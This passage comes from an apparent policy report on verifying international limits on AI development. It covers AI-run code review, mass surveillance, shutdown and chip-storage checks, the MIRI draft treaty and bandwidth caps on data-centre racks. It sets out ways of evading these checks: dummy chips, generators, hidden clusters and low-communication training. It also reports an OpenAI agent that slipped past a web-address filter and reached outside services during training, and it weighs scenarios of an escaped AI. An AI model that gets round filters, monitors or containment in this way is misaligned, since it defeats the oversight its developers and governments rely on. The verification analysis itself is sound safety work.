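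For declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all the code a company writes and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, without showing the code to a foreign inspector. The inspector would have to know that all the code goes through the review, and both sides would have to trust that nobody can trick the AI system and that it isn't trying to sabotage the check. Human auditors could also live on site. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

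Scher also thinks highly of a check on training runs that could make secret research less useful. A hidden team might discover a better training method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to benefit fully, and inspectors would monitor nearly all of those. Anyone training on a monitored cluster would have to submit the code, which reviewers would check for methods unknown before the ban. The team could therefore use its discovery only on its own small stock of chips. The check is only as reliable as the chip count, and Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem for the whole scheme.

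Automating research could weaken the checks that rely on people. A project that once needed 1,000 researchers might need ten people and thousands of copies of a model. If each insider has a one in a thousand chance of leaking each year, as assumed earlier, the yearly chance of a leak would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Verifiers would then have to monitor the AI systems themselves, using software to scan the prompts and outputs of permitted models for banned research. Scher points out that people have fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to closely monitoring humans. But inference takes few chips, so the monitoring would have to cover almost every cluster.

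Plan A relies on such monitoring. One of its modellers, commenting under Mowshowitz's post on the plan, claims that a covert project could not use publicly deployed models for AI research without being detected. The modeller estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that such a project reaches very advanced AI undetected before 2040, and about 50 per cent that the deal collapses or seriously degrades by then. On these estimates, politics is a bigger threat to the agreement than a successful secret laboratory.

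### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

Checks on sites and specialists are of little use if almost anyone can do serious damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument for surveillance in such a world has five steps:

1. Continued research may produce a technology that makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups.
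2. Governments may be unable to remove the materials, if they are as common as glass, or to suppress the idea, since other people would rediscover it.
3. Some people would use the technology whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.
4. Persuasion and deterrence cannot reduce that number to zero. Bostrom guesses that halving it would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new weapon might be so destructive that a handful of users would be enough.
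5. The state therefore has to stop each attempt before it succeeds, which means watching everyone closely enough to notice the preparations.

Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. The second step of the argument is probably the weakest for AI, because today's most dangerous models need expensive chips that few people own, and governments can control those chips without monitoring everybody. The argument becomes stronger once a model has made a cheap weapon available, or once ordinary computers can run such a model.

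He illustrates the conclusion with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's 18th-century design for a prison in which a guard could see every inmate. Its parts have deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a computer system, where software classifies what the wearer is doing. If the software detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the recording and may ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them.

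Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not estimate what the system would cost in practice, but suggests it might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

He also has serious reservations about such a system, which could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual lives or beliefs, and make everyone cautious and conventional. It would take years to build, possibly longer than the warning time before an attack, so he considers building it in advance and leaving it on standby. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". The paper presents the threat as one reason for more surveillance and does not claim that this reason outweighs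 the others. Critics sometimes miss this, as when the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treated his proposal as a universal remedy. Its author later accepted a reader's correction.

Population surveillance is also a poor way for two rival states to check on each other. It lets a government watch its citizens, but the rival mainly wants to know what the government is doing. A state that runs the tags can exempt its own weapons scientists. Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that it would worsen conflict between states. Surveillance could silence the informants the rival depends on, since a state that records every conversation will probably catch a scientist who tries to report a secret laboratory.

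For the near term, Bostrom suggests narrower measures that amount to targeted surveillance. Governments could track key biological materials, check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and require suppliers to know their customers. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would also help enforce a ban on AI-designed pathogens, because the user of a model still has to turn the design into a living organism.

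### What AI changes in the cost of watching

Until recently, the labour required limited how many people a state could watch. Watching someone for the 16 hours a day they are awake takes two people working eight-hour shifts, so a state that wanted to watch everyone would need about twice as many watchers as citizens. Secret police forces therefore had to choose their targets.

AI removes most of that labour. Suppose a person speaks and hears 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens, and a model can read a million tokens for a dollar. Checking a transcript of everything the person says and hears would then cost about 4 cents a day, or $15 a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the decline in the cost of AI output at about 98 per cent a year. A system that read only messages and transcripts would therefore be inexpensive, but a full panopticon would still be expensive, because cameras, networks and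 storage do not get cheaper at that rate and analysing video takes far more computation than reading text.

AI could also help inspectors. A human auditor at an AI company can read only a small sample of its code, whereas AI software could examine every change overnight. It could also compare purchase orders, travel records and electricity use across thousands of firms. States could use existing models for this if an agreement allowed those models to run.

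AI also helps people evade surveillance, for instance by producing plausible emails and research notes that conceal a laboratory's real work. The more fake material there is, the more valuable an insider who knows the truth becomes. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that intelligence from human sources still matters.

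People still have to investigate the alarms that the software raises, question suspects and decide whether to act. AI has reduced the cost of this work much less than the cost of watching.

### Why most alarms would be false

When violations are rare, even an accurate system raises mostly false alarms. Let *r* be the share of people who are breaking the rules, *h* the share of violators whom the system flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then:

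*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

In a hypothetical country with a billion adults, one in a million is planning something terrible, a share taken from Bostrom. A surveillance system flags 99 per cent of these people and only 0.1 per cent of innocent people. For comparison, the table also shows the same system applied to 30,000 AI researchers, of whom one in a thousand is secretly doing banned work.

| | Whole population | AI researchers |
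|---|---|---|
| People watched | 1,000,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Violators | 1,000 | 30 |
| Violators flagged | 990 | 30 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,000,000 | 30 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

The system is equally accurate in both columns. Targeted surveillance does better because the people it watches are much more likely to be violators.

A panopticon that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of a billion people every day would produce a million false alarms a day. At ten hours each, the state would need about 1.8 million investigators to check them. A large state could cope with a million false alarms if they came only once, because 5,000 investigators could check them in a year. If the daily errors were independent, about 30 per cent of the population would come under suspicion at least once a year. In reality the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people,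 such as chemists, drone hobbyists and foreigners.

A second check of equal quality would reduce the million false alarms to about a thousand, roughly the number of real ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. It would probably reduce them by less, because whatever made an innocent chemist look suspicious the first time is likely to do so again.

A government's tolerance for these errors would depend on how frightened its people are. Bostrom supposes that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a system ten times better than the one in the table, with a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 over the whole period. In a treaty between rivals, a false alarm about a foreign laboratory may also lead to an accusation of cheating, and a state that has heard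 several unfounded accusations may ignore a correct one.

### Abuse and entrenched power

A government can misuse an accurate surveillance system more easily than an inaccurate one, because software that can recognise a bomb-maker's purchases can also recognise a journalist's sources. Scher warns that many of the mechanisms could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research if states adopt them without safeguards. A treaty might increase this risk by giving a government a respectable reason to watch its scientists. Another advantage of whistleblower schemes is that they pose little danger of this kind.

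The most serious fear is that surveillance could make bad government permanent. Dictatorships have often ended because people organised in secret, officials changed sides or soldiers refused orders. All of these are harder if the state hears every conversation, so a future reformer might never get the chance to dismantle the system.

In defence of surveillance, Bostrom describes a system that could operate only with the consent of several independent bodies and would show each official only what a given task requires. He also argues that a careful system introduced in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. In a milder version, only people on a list of serious suspects would wear the tags. These safeguards would be more convincing in a country whose courts already restrain its police. A treaty between the United States and China would have to work in both countries, and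 neither could easily check how the other treated the people it watched.

### Is tracking chips already a surveillance state?

When Plan A appeared in July 2026, many readers objected that its chip controls would create a global panopticon. Scott Alexander answered them at Astral Codex Ten by comparing the rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government and accept inspections, and this has not turned the United States into a dictatorship. He thinks chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and their owners are larger. He also points out that hardly anyone protested when the Trump administration quietly adopted rules in January 2026 that make AI chipmakers verify their customers' identity and have an outside laboratory test their chips.

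Alexander accepts some drawbacks. Chipmaking, now about as regulated as the average American industry, would become one of the most tightly regulated. If production of ordinary computers were on course to double, governments might have to tax them or require designs that can't train AI. From 2030, Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The technologist Ramez Naam, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism" despite its good intentions. Mowshowitz replies that existing laws restrict freedom more, and for worse reasons, and that Naam compares the plan with an imaginary future in which unregulated AI causes no disasters. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder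 of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the two sides mostly disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive. He suggests that they agree in advance on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of those signs appear.

Alexander mainly defends Plan A's rules about where chips are, but the plan would also let governments check what runs on them. According to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, network taps in the data centres would give governments access to readable text from almost all inference. If people use AI for business, politics and private advice, a government could then read nearly everything that matters to them. This objection applies regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

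Plan A includes a promise that some consumer services will keep no record of conversations. The essay replies that this full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion would run without it. At the rate Google processed text in late 2025, 100,000 H100-equivalents could handle only about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages, per person per month, though more efficient models would raise that figure. More fundamentally, the essay objects that nothing in the plan forces either government to keep the promise, and that both could drop it without weakening their checks on each other.

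Alexander responds to this kind of worry by saying that AI companies already monitor conversations. OpenAI banned the account of someone who later killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The case shows that private companies read some conversations, but a company that may call the police is still very different from a government with its own tap on every data centre.

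In reply to the essay, one of Plan A's creators at the AI Futures Project said that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private inference and without the ban on open-weight models. The creator conceded that governments might adopt a more authoritarian version, but argued that surveillance would be even worse if AI companies raced or the two countries fought over AI. The creator made an exception for Plan S, the complete shutdown, under which the data centres would be idle and there would be no conversations to read.

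## Switching data centres off and proving that they stay off

A data centre that must stay off is much easier to check than one that may run its chips but not train AI, because the verifier only has to find out whether the chips are on, rather than what they are computing. Inspecting an idle site also exposes few secrets, because no customer data or new code passes through it and the owner can remove the disks before inspectors arrive.

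### A pause that nobody checked

OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a developer can stop work at short notice. On 20 September, one of its AI agents was training on a search task and was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter on web addresses and reached a public chatbot service (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October.

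No rival verified OpenAI's pause, and outsiders can't easily tell how long it lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, counting from the incident. But Condon reports that the decision to halt development came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, which would make the general pause about six days long. The pause also didn't cover older models, or the newest ones when they worked without tools, so a rival reading OpenAI's electricity meters might have noticed very little.

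OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, its first halt on safety grounds according to Fortune (2026). Its policy required a pause once a model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI itself decided whether the model had reached that level. Its main competitor, Anthropic, did not follow. It said that its most capable models would need no pause if it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A treaty would have to replace these private judgements with evidence that rivals could check themselves.

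### Power-off, storage, destruction and an end to production

A government can cut the power to its chips, lock them away, destroy them, or close the factories that make them. The times below are rough estimates for a state that cooperates.

| Measure | Time to carry out | Time to reverse | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Hours | Hours to days | That the site stays off, all the time |
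| Sealing racks, or moving chips to a guarded store | Weeks | Days to months | That the seals are intact and the chips are still there |
| Destroying chips | Months | Years | That each chip is beyond repair, once |
| Ending chip production | Days | Months, or over a decade if states scrap the machinery | That a few large factories are idle |

Cutting power to data centres is the fastest measure, but it requires the most monitoring afterwards. Destroying the chips removes the need for monitoring, provided that inspectors saw the destruction and counted the remains. Ending chip production is easy to confirm but works slowly, because it doesn't affect chips that already exist.

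A shutdown is easy to reverse. A state that decides to cheat, or one that finds its rival cheating, can switch its chips back on within days.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included a shutdown rule in its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body under the council would do the daily work.

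Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. It would keep a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because the draft's own appendix allows two years for inspectors to start monitoring the smallest clusters. They would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day and those above 100 by day 100.

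The draft then caps the size of training runs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft justifies the margin partly by citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If this continued, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ does today. The draft also bans much AI research for this reason.

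Article VII deals with how owners use their chips. States would accept continuous checks at declared sites, which might include resident inspectors, cameras, power and heat readings, and recomputation. The technical body could also limit the connections between chips so that the chips can run models but not train them. If the body judges that these measures do not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors or another approved method would have to continually confirm that it stays off.

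Ordinarily, a verifier with weak instruments remains uncertain. Under this rule in Article VII, the prover loses the use of its chips until the instruments improve, so it has a good reason to help improve them. A general who does not want foreigners to examine a military data centre's work could also leave the chips off and show the inspectors that they are off.

The voting rules could undermine this, because each member of the Executive Council may veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including a decision that a site must be switched off. China or the United States could then block an order to switch off its own chips. Short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites also need the consent of the whole council, so a member suspected of hiding a site could block one. The other side would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, and then on sanctions or, as a last resort, the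 cyberattacks and military strikes that the draft permits. A safer rule would keep chips off until both governments agreed that they could check them.

### How inspectors would know that a site is off

The power use and heat that can reveal a hidden data centre also show whether a declared one is running. If the owner restarted an entire site with 100,000 H100s, which would use 140 megawatts when busy, a meter at the substation would show it immediately, and a satellite with a heat-sensitive camera would probably show it on its next clear pass.

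A small restart is harder to see. An idle site still needs power for lights, fire protection and the inspectors' cameras. If these take 1 per cent of the normal supply, or 1.4 megawatts, the same power could run 1,000 H100s. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, those chips would reach the 10²⁴ cap in about 12 days. Inspectors would therefore want technicians to disconnect the cables that power the racks and to supply the lights, fire protection and cameras through a separate, much thinner line.

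Inspectors would also put seals on rack doors, circuit breakers and generators. A seal is a tag or loop that nobody can open without leaving a mark. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, according to the MIRI draft. Seals don't prevent entry, and inspectors learn of a breach only when they next check. All 100,000 chips could reach the draft's cap in under three hours, while a run of 10²⁷ operations would take them about four months. Inspectors who visited monthly would interrupt the four-month run but would discover the three-hour run only after it had finished. Cameras and meters that report live would warn them of both.

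Idle chips are easier to fake than working ones, because a dummy circuit board looks just like a chip with no power. An owner could send the real chips to a secret site and leave dummies in their place before the inspectors arrive to seal the racks. Inspectors would have to switch on and test a random sample before sealing the racks, and then watch the exits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty set a precedent for this. For 13 years it let inspectors wait outside former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. An AI chip fits in a rucksack, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search people as well as lorries.

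An owner might also disconnect from the grid and run the chips on diesel generators. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips about 20. These figures seem to cover only the chips, and cooling and other equipment might double them. Either way, a camera on the access road would be enough to spot the tankers supplying a large restart.

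### Emergency shutdown

Governments may need to switch off a data centre before they have negotiated any agreement, for instance if an AI system has escaped its developer's control or criminals are using an AI system for a huge cyberattack. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what this would take. Authorities would try to find out which computers the system was running on, perhaps by tracing its internet address. To stop it from spreading, they could require cloud companies, online banks and freelance work sites to check that their customers are human, and they would then cut the power.

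Switching off an AI system is fairly simple as long as it stays inside data centres. If it has copied itself onto large numbers of personal computers, the remaining options are desperate: blacking out parts of the electricity grid, destroying electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, or releasing cyberweapons that disable the infected machines. Barnett and colleagues are unsure that any of these would work. They also recommend automatic cut-outs for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one part does not bring down the rest.

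They judge that controls at the level of the data centre, including kill switches for chips, face no technological hurdles. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, so it would be wise to test such switches before relying on them.

If the United States shut down its largest data centres to contain an escaped AI system, China would want to know that they were off, and the United States would worry that China was using the time to catch up. Inspectors could not reach hundreds of sites within hours, so the two governments would have to rely on satellites and each other's assurances unless they had installed meters and cameras beforehand.

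### Plan S and the chip supply

The deal behind Plan S, the complete shutdown sketched alongside Plan A, may break down after some years. If the chips and factories still exist, the race could then restart almost where it stopped. Some people would therefore also dismantle the factories that make AI chips and the machines that equip those factories.

There are few targets. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. The most advanced factories need lithography machines the size of a school bus to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to replicate the supply chain.

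A milder version would stop the production of AI chips but let existing ones run. Barnett and colleagues argue that rivals could easily verify this from satellite images and electricity use, and that it might delay dangerous AI by decades. Their case depends partly on the possibility that nobody had built enough hardware to make dangerous AI by mid-2025, when they were writing. They cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If that forecast was roughly right, much of the hardware they hoped to prevent already exists.

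The strongest reason to hesitate over Plan S is that even a small hidden cluster would put its team ahead of everyone else, and the team could work on better algorithms for as long as the shutdown lasted. Suppose the team has 100,000 H100s, only 0.05 per cent of the compute that AI 2040 assumes for the start of 2029, and in ten years finds algorithms that make each chip 100 times as useful. Its cluster could then do as much as 10 million H100s running the old algorithms.

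Dismantling the factories would weaken such a project by leaving it unable to replace failed chips. If 20 per cent of its chips failed each year, about 11,000 would be left after ten years, doing the work of 1.1 million. If only 5 per cent failed each year, 60,000 would be left, and the project would still be formidable. Its strength therefore depends heavily on how long carefully maintained chips last and how fast a small, isolated team can make discoveries.

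Storing chips is better than destroying them if the main danger is a secret project, because a rival that still had its chips could overtake the project soon after finding it. A rival that had destroyed its chips and factories could only demand that the cheat stop, or attack the site. Destroying chips makes sense if the main danger is that the treaty will collapse openly and everyone will race again.

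The MIRI draft would keep the chips. It says that destroying them would lengthen the time a state needs to break out of the treaty, but argues that this is probably not worth losing all the benefits of running existing models. It mentions some compromises for governments that worry about withdrawal, such as installing a switch in each side's data centres that lets the other side disable them permanently. Both sides could also move important sites to third countries, which could confiscate the hardware if either side left. Governments would also have to decide what to do about ordinary chips, since some of the factories and machines that make AI chips also make phone chips. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that inspectors could let this production continue and make sure that the factories made no AI chips. But a factory that still makes phone chips could return to making AI chips much sooner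 than one that has been dismantled.

### What a year of idle data centres would cost

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest American builders of data centres, planned to spend about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). If the buildings and equipment all last five years and lose value evenly, a year of idleness wastes a fifth of that spending, or $148 billion. The loss is $185 billion if they last four years and $123 billion if they last six.

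Users would also lose whatever the services are worth to them above the price they pay. Adding the price as well would count part of the cost twice, because companies pay for their equipment out of what customers pay them. If a billion people each value AI at $10 a month more than they pay for it, losing it for a year would cost them $120 billion. That would bring the total to about $270 billion, or a little under 1 per cent of American economic output.

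Scher compares AI with CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The CFC market was then worth around $10 billion. In an AI shutdown, the idle equipment alone would cost about 15 times that amount each year, without adjusting for inflation, so commercial opposition would be much stronger.

The $270 billion figure may be too high in some respects. Part of the companies' spending goes on warehouses and ordinary computing, which a shutdown would not affect. AI chips also lose value largely because better ones replace them, and under the MIRI draft nobody could design better ones. Chips in storage might therefore lose little value in a year.

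The omissions on the other side are probably larger. The sum ignores equipment bought before 2026, all other American companies and the whole of China. It leaves out the disruption to firms that have reorganised around AI, investors' and lenders' losses if share prices fell, and any medical or scientific discoveries the idle models would have made. It also excludes the harm from disasters that a shutdown might prevent. The MIRI draft treats even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and people who agree would consider $270 billion a year cheap. Less worried governments would look for a way to stop training while the chips went on serving customers, which would avoid much of the cost.

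## Limits on the connections between chips

A data centre can answer customers' prompts while passing very little data between its racks, but training a large model in the usual way moves enormous amounts between them. An agreement could therefore leave the chips running and restrict the connections between racks. Technicians could remove the backend network, the fast links that racks use for training, and cap the speed of the frontend network, which carries prompts and answers into and out of each rack.

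### How much data training and inference move

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose training Meta described in unusual detail. Meta divided its chips into groups of 128 H100s, each with roughly the processing power of one modern rack. Each group kept a full copy of the model and processed its own share of the text. Each step took 6.2 seconds, after which every group had to send out its corrections to the weights and receive the average across all groups. With 405 billion weights and two bytes for each correction, that is about 810 gigabytes in each direction per step, or 130 gigabytes a second.

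When the same 128 chips run the finished model, they might read 40,000 tokens a second. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, and the text comes to 85 kilobytes a second. Training moves about 1.5 million times as much data, because copies of a model in training have to exchange updates at every step, while copies answering customers can work independently.

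In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by Scher, measured the gap on real hardware. They joined two servers, each with two older Nvidia chips, and recorded the traffic between them. Training small language models produced between 1 and 3 gigabytes a second. Answering questions with a larger model produced about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less. Four chips do not represent a data centre well, but the result agrees with the calculation that the gap is many orders of magnitude.

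### Why unplugging the fast cables is not enough

Removing the backend network is the simplest measure, and an inspector can confirm it by looking. It would probably do little on its own, because the frontend network in a modern data centre is also very fast.

Newer racks may have much faster backend links than the 400 gigabytes a second given earlier. If each of a rack's 72 chips has its own 50-gigabyte-a-second link, the total is 3.6 terabytes a second. Estimates for such a rack are 4 terabytes a second on the backend and 1 terabyte a second on the frontend, both with wide margins of error.

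If a model has a trillion weights and developers store each correction in one byte, a full update is 1 terabyte. The backend would carry it in a quarter of a second and the frontend in one second. A training step for a model of this size might take ten seconds, and racks can send one update while they calculate the next. Moving the traffic to the frontend would therefore slow training very little.

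The verifier also needs to cap the frontend, since a cap on one network is useless if data can go through the other.

Some inference also uses the backend. An operator may have one group of racks read a prompt and send a large file of the model's intermediate calculations to another group, which writes the answer. Without the backend, operators would have to rewrite their software so that each conversation stays within one rack. Alternatively, the agreement could leave small islands of a few connected racks and cap each island's traffic. This would be easier for operators but would allow somewhat larger training runs inside an island.

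### Choosing the cap

A cap on the connections between chips has to be high enough to carry customers' text but low enough to obstruct training. Published proposals for the cap differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

The strictest limit, 100 kilobytes per second per rack, comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* It is based on Google's traffic, which averaged about 20 kilobytes per second per rack in late 2025, as calculated earlier, and allows about five times that much.

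Scher and Thiergart start instead from the bandwidth that training needs, and reach almost the same number. They assume that a developer could cut the 130 gigabytes a second of ordinary training by a factor of 10,000, to 13 megabytes a second, by exchanging updates 100 times less often and compressing each one by a factor of 100. They propose a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second to slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold.

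Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for a system the company has not yet built, proposes a much looser cap. Lucid wants honest operators not to notice the cap, even if their customers send mostly images.

| Cap per rack, each way | Reasoning behind it | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | Five times Google's average text traffic | 116 days |
| 125 KB/s | Slows low-communication training about 100 times (Scher and Thiergart) | 93 days |
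| 1 MB/s | Lies between training and inference in a four-chip test (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 12 days |
| 10 MB/s | Leaves room for a few megabytes of text a second | 28 hours |
| 125 MB/s | Twice the heaviest expected image traffic (Lucid Computing) | 2.2 hours |

The two strictest caps are probably too low for current hardware. Google's 20 kilobytes is an average over all its chips, including those that were training models or idle, and a rack that serves customers at full speed handles far more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the upper end at about 10,000 tokens a second per chip, or 1.4 megabytes a second for a 72-chip rack. Lucid estimates 1.8 megabytes a second for plain text, and 5 or 6 with encryption and formatting. Under a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, such a rack would be idle most of the time.

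Scher and Thiergart think that text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, in which case the busiest rack's text would fit within about 90 kilobytes a second. But compressing text that tightly would probably require a second language model at each end of the cable. Without such compression, a cap that doesn't interfere with text services has to be between 1 and 10 megabytes a second, and it will have to rise as chips get faster.

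### Holding the traffic to the cap

Scher and Thiergart describe network equipment with a physical switch that sets its speed to either 1 megabit a second or the normal 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors can check the switch's position on visits or through cameras, without learning anything about the model's weights, the code or the customers' data. Scher and Thiergart rate the measure as highly feasible within two years, mostly with existing technology.

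Operators need the fast position because they sometimes have to load a new model. At 1 megabit a second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a fast period about every 48 hours, but the data sent during it would need to be checked. A 1-terabyte update takes 20 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, and the essay cites work in which developers merged separately trained models after the equivalent of about four days of training on one rack. Without checks, operators might therefore use the fast periods to combine training done on separate racks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose sending new weights first to a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm that they belong to an approved model and pass them on. Loading a model only sends data in, so the cap on outgoing data could stay in force throughout.

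Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a version in which a small program on each server counts the bytes and reports them every 15 seconds. One alarm goes off if the rate exceeds 1 megabyte a second. Because short bursts can fall between two readings, another goes off if the total exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour. They think a team could install such a system with a few weeks of work and no new hardware, but admit that the prover could easily falsify it, because the program runs on the prover's own machines. That might be acceptable for a company that wants to reassure its own government, but under a treaty between rivals, the limiter would have to be a sealed device on the cable, and both sides would have to examine it first. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a limiter from programmable network cards that restricts individual trays, the shelves that hold the chips in a rack.

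The verifier also has to account for every other way data can enter or leave a rack. Scher and Thiergart say that 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a rack to take part in a training run. They suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals. A rack's unlisted channels should together carry less than the cap, because otherwise the cap no longer sets the real limit on the rack's communication.

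The equipment would cost little compared with the racks. The burden on developers is harder to estimate, and it depends on how strict the design is. Under Lucid's design, a rack may only take in requests and return outputs. Any web search or program that a model calls for has to run on a computer elsewhere, which sends the result back as a new request. Lucid expects this to require modest changes for companies that already use standard serving software. The design would disrupt researchers' work more, because they often debug interactively, install new packages and run unusual code on the chips. It would also disrupt fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further for a special purpose. Lucid thinks much of the disrupted work could continue outside the capped racks.

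Companies use many of their chips for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers, and some customers use AI chips for other work, such as weather simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test how a cap would affect these uses. It would presumably make any program that splits one large calculation across many racks very slow, including programs unrelated to AI.

### Images and video

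Lucid's cap is so loose because it has to allow for images. Lucid estimates that a model takes in about 4 bytes for each token of text but 50 to 150 bytes for each token of an image, so a rack that mostly reads images could need 30 to 60 megabytes a second.

In the four-chip test, generating one image every two seconds used up to 700 kilobytes a second, close to the 1-megabyte limit. Generating short videos produced less traffic, because each video took so much computation that the chips rarely had anything to send. This is encouraging for video output, but a production rack has far more chips than the test servers and would finish videos much more often.

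Video input is harder to fit under a bandwidth cap. An AI agent that operates a computer may need a constant view of the screen, and one that controls a robot needs video from its cameras. A compressed high-definition stream takes about 600 kilobytes a second. A rack capped at 100 kilobytes a second could not receive one stream, and a rack capped at 10 megabytes a second could receive about 16.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that most racks could handle text only, while a few handled larger files under additional oversight. They also suggest caps that differ by direction, so that models could take in images but output only text. Both ideas weaken the limits. Exempt racks act like the hidden chips discussed earlier. If 2 per cent of racks have no effective cap and nothing else checks them, the caps can slow training by a factor of 50 at most. A cap high enough to let video in also lets in more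 model weights, which matters a great deal for reinforcement learning.

A verifier might therefore prefer to ban video services on monitored racks, at least at first. Scher and Thiergart accept that blocking images and video would be costly but think the stakes might justify it. The cost would grow if robots and agents that watch screens became a large part of the industry.

### Training that communicates less

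The times in the table of caps apply to a full, uncompressed update. Researchers have spent several years finding ways to train with much less communication, mostly so that people could pool chips in different cities. How strict a cap has to be depends on how well these methods work.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes each copy has made since the shared starting point and continue from the result. In the original experiments, a small model with 150 million weights did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with an exchange at every step. Larger models may need more frequent exchanges. Scher and Thiergart cite a follow-up on a model with 1.1 billion weights, in which results were slightly worse with 125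 steps between exchanges and worse still with 500.

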